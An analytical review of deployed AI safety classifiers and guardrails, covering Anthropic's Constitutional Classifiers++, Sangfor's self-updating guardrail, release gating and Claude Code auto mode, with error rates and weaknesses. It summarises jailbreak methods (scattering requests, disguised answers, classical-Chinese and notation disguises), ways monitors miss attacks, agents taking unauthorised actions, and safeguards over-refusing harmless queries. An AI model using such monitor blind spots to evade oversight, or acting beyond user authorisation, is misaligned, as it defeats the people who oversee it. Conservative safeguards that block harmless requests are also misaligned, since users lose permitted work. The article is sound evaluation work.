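Snowflake, a data-platform company, ran an internal trial of a detector for dangerous agent activity. Three language models reviewed every agent run, including those the detector had passed, and people settled their disagreements. Among roughly 12,000 runs by engineering staff, the detector had flagged three people. One case involved an agent that had gone wrong, and the other two were ordinary software development that looked like someone mapping a network. Snowflake doesn't report how many misses the review found, which would have been the most useful figure.

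### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published more about its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse than is usual for a deployed guardrail. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the 2025 version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public challenge found one universal jailbreak against it.

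Cunningham and colleagues then found two kinds of attack that could get past that design. One scatters a harmful request through a longer text, and the other has the main model disguise its answer. Both make the main model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions without these attacks, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The loss of capability varies enough between attacks that attackers could probably find one that reduces it less.

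The team built three successors and compared them with its own version of the 2025 design:

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Testers' queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
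| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic puts its cost at roughly 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4. A probe reads activations from every layer of the main model while it writes, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores as

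z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

OpenAI also uses a first stage that needs little compute, but Cunningham and colleagues note that it detects a topic, such as biology, rather than jailbreak attempts.

Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences and only one of them turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate towards 50% throughout the shared beginning. The team therefore averages the raw score over 16 tokens (pieces of words) to get z̄_t at position t, and weights the loss at that position by

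w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_t′),

where the sum covers every position t′ in the exchange. Positions with low scores get very little weight, so the probe can treat a harmless beginning as harmless even if the exchange later turns harmful. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight, as it should, because a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by human testers whose attacks had never been used in training. The probe and the external classifier agreed less in how they ranked these exchanges than two external classifiers did. Combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, because each caught some that the other missed. The team chose the best weights for the combination on the test data, though equal weights did nearly as well. It also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any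 point, even after some harmful text had appeared, and acknowledges that this may understate the attacks' success rate.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which a classifier scored live requests without acting on them. Anthropic describes the figure as refusals of harmless queries, but in the paper it is a share of all queries, which would include any real attacks, so false positives can make up at most 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic also describes it as an 87% drop, which is relative to the 0.38% published in 2025. The drop is about a third relative to the 0.073% from the team's own version of the old design. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

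Evidence on missed attacks comes only from red-teaming. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, a lower rate than the 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. If both systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because the team changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight target questions between the tests.

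The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. The paper first defines one as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of questions in a domain. The claim uses a stricter definition, which requires the strategy to work on all eight questions and produce answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers did find an attack that was classed as a high-risk vulnerability, which means it worked on at least six of the eight, so it could count as universal under the first definition.

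A bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. Testers in one programme found none for the two-classifier system in 569,000 queries. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

These results don't cover prompt injection or jailbreaks on other subjects. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work for Anthropic, published the paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, but its reviewers presumably couldn't inspect the traffic. They thank the British and American government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions, but don't give those results separately. They also don't report any review of the traffic that passed, so the detection rate on real attacks is unknown. During development, they found that bugs in the surrounding software worked as jailbreaks however good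 the classifier was.

### A guardrail updated for six new threats

Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, runs a guardrail with 1.7 billion parameters for its customers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, published in August 2026 by the company and university researchers, describes a system that has been the main way of updating it since April. Sangfor learns of new threats from customers, its own red team, published research and security forums. It also searches live traffic for subjects that are missing from the training data. The system turns each conversation x into a list of numbers and measures its average distance from the ten nearest training examples:

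s(x) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(x, x′)),

where cos is close to 1 for two conversations with similar meaning. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile for the training data itself, groups similar ones and alerts staff once a group has 30 members. Staff then decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use or noise. This takes much less work than random review, but it can't estimate the number of misses. An attack that resembles the training data won't stand out, and one that somebody uses only five times won't reach 30.

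For each confirmed threat, staff supply a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new disguise, the models apply it to both kinds of request, as in *DARWIN*. The system runs the current guardrail eight times on each example. It keeps every example that the guardrail got wrong at least once or classified with low confidence, but only some of the easy ones. Leaving out all the easy examples lowered F1 by 8 to 9 points for the two threats where the team tried it.

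Sangfor retrains the guardrail on everything kept so far, which helps it retain what it learned from earlier threats. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, while the old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These figures don't include the time before anyone notices the threat, which could be much longer.

The paper evaluates six threats. Three are disguises for familiar requests, and three are subjects that the guardrail had not covered. The test sets come from production traffic, plus some harmless prompts that staff wrote. The team removed the examples it had used to start each update before drawing the tests. These are the F1 scores, in percent, with two static guardrails for comparison:

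| Threat | Before updates | After all six | Qwen3Guard-8B | YuFeng-XGuard-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.1 | 21.2 | 10.6 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 55.4 | 88.8 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 | 63.2 | 84.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 97.9 | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 77.6 | 78.4 |

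The static guardrails had no training on these threats, so the table measures the value of updating, not which guardrail is better designed. Some of the gap also comes from differences in policy. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the country where it operates, and a guardrail built for other rules may not be designed to flag false claims about who owns a territory. AdaptiveGuard, which updates itself when prompts look unfamiliar, scored only 18.8 on those claims because they read like ordinary text and never triggered an update.

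F1 also doesn't show whether an update reduced missed detections or false positives. In the test, the detection rate for gambling rose from 42.6% to 98.9% and the false-positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. For role play, the detection rate hardly changed, from 97.4% to 97.7%, but the false-positive rate fell from 66.9% to 1.7%.

To check the results from its own traffic, the team tested the guardrail on about 500 attacks from each of three published methods, one for each disguise. These sets contain no harmless prompts, so precision is always 100% and F1 is higher than the detection rate r, with F1 = 2r/(1 + r). The final F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4 correspond to detection rates of 89%, 94% and 86%, up from 60%, 70% and 56% before the updates, so the gains carry over to attacks from outside the company. But the smallest Qwen3Guard, without an update, caught 96% of the published role-play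 attacks.

The team also tracked six public benchmarks for regressions. From the first version to the last, F1 rose by between 0.1 and 3 points on five of them and fell by 0.2 on the sixth, a moderation test from OpenAI. On that test, the gambling update had lowered F1 from 77.8 to 73.8 before the next update brought it back to about 77. Improving a guardrail on known threats can also make it worse at the next one. A corrective stage of training in the role-play update improved the results for all five threats learned so far, but lowered F1 on the mathematical disguise, which the guardrail hadn't yet trained on, from 73.2 to 68.7.

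At least one static guardrail still beat the final version of Sangfor's guardrail on five of the six benchmarks. The largest gap was on XSTest, where YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored 92.6 and Sangfor's guardrail scored 82.7.

Between April and June, 15 threats needed an update, and the system handled 14 without staff taking over. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. The count includes only threats that somebody found, so 14 out of 15 isn't a detection rate. The paper gives no false-positive rate for live traffic as a whole and no estimate of how many attacks still get through.

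### When to release an update

An operator releases a gated update only if it passes conditions set in advance. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the abstract of a conference talk, describes a guardrail updated this way. Attacking agents search the live guardrail for misses, and the developers retrain it on confirmed misses and on legitimate prompts it wrongly blocked. A new version ships only if recall holds and false positives stay within a budget.

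With d for detection rates and f for false-positive rates, the two conditions are

d_new(k) ≥ d_old(k) − δ for every attack category k, and
f_new(j) ≤ F(j) for every group j of harmless traffic,

where δ is the largest loss of detection that the operator will accept and F(j) the limit on false positives for that group. Checking each category separately matters because a large gain in one could otherwise hide a loss in another. The second condition would have stopped the retrained version of WARD, with its many false alarms on harmless pop-ups.

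Sangfor's rule, described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, uses F1 instead. A new version can go live if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any earlier threat. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system writes new training data. In the remaining cases, the new version goes through the corrective stage of training. After a second failure, staff take over.

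This rule has some weaknesses. F1 lets better detection make up for more false positives, and the rule doesn't include the six public benchmarks. The five-point limit applies to each update separately, so a guardrail could lose four points on an old threat at each of six updates, pass every time, and end up 24 points worse. That didn't happen here, but requiring a comparison with a fixed earlier version would prevent it. The paper also seems to use the same test sets for the release decision and the published scores. If so, a guardrail had to score at least 95 on each new threat to be released, and the published scores on those threats will tend to be a little higher than scores on fresh data.

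A bad version can also pass by chance. Suppose the limit on false positives is 0.1% and the operator tests on 10,000 harmless requests. A version whose true rate is right at the limit has a 58% chance of producing ten flags or fewer. If the operator allows only four flags, the chance of passing falls to about 3%. But if developers test ten such versions, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is still about 26%. The problem gets worse if they reuse the same sample and adjust the guardrail to fix its mistakes on it, so the final check needs data that was not used in retraining.

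A sensible last step is a shadow deployment, in which the operator runs the new version beside the old one on the same live requests and reviews the requests where their verdicts differ. This quickly reveals new false alarms and attacks that only one version catches. It can't reveal attacks that both miss, so it doesn't replace random review.

### Published figures for other deployed classifiers

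Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both false positives and false negatives for a deployed classifier, which few such accounts do. Claude Code is a coding agent, and auto mode lets it act without asking the user to approve each step. Before a potentially risky action, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides whether the user has authorised it. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tool responses, so neither those explanations nor instructions injected into tool responses can influence it directly. A separate probe checks tool responses for prompt injection, but the post doesn't give its detection rate.

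The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

| | Real tool calls wrongly blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of test items | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second stage removes nearly all the false positives but more than doubles the share of real unauthorised actions that get through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. These cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude actions that nobody noticed. Most are mistakes by an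 overeager agent, not attacks. The 10,000 ordinary tool calls came from Anthropic's own staff.

An outside test apparently gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, describes 128 scenarios that varied how specific the user's instructions were and how much damage the agent could do. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that it should have blocked and blocked 22 of 111 that it should have allowed. Part of the difference arises because auto mode is designed to allow some actions, such as edits to files within the project, without running the classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it still allowed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. Claude Opus supplied the labels, with some human checking, and reasonable people may disagree about what the user authorised in these scenarios.

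The alternative to auto mode is to have a person approve each action, and people aren't very good at this. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, which implies that the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

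Other published figures mostly give the share of traffic flagged, and they count different things:

| Classifier | Share flagged or blocked | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% | query |
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% | harmless tool call |
| Snowflake's agent detector | under 0.2% | agent run |
| Claude Fable 5's safeguards | under 5% | session |

If 0.05% of queries are flagged, about 1% of sessions with 20 independent queries would contain at least one flag. Snowflake's rate amounts to at most 36 of the roughly 18,000 runs it screens each day, but the company doesn't say how many of those flags are correct. The accounts of Constitutional Classifiers++ and auto mode give no figure for the delay users experience, though the first reports how much computation it uses.

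The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. When the safeguards trigger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger far more often for some users than the average suggests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests affected by the safeguards, Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6%. If the safeguards account for the whole drop, they changed the outcome on at least 37.6% of the questions, which could make the model much less useful to a working scientist.
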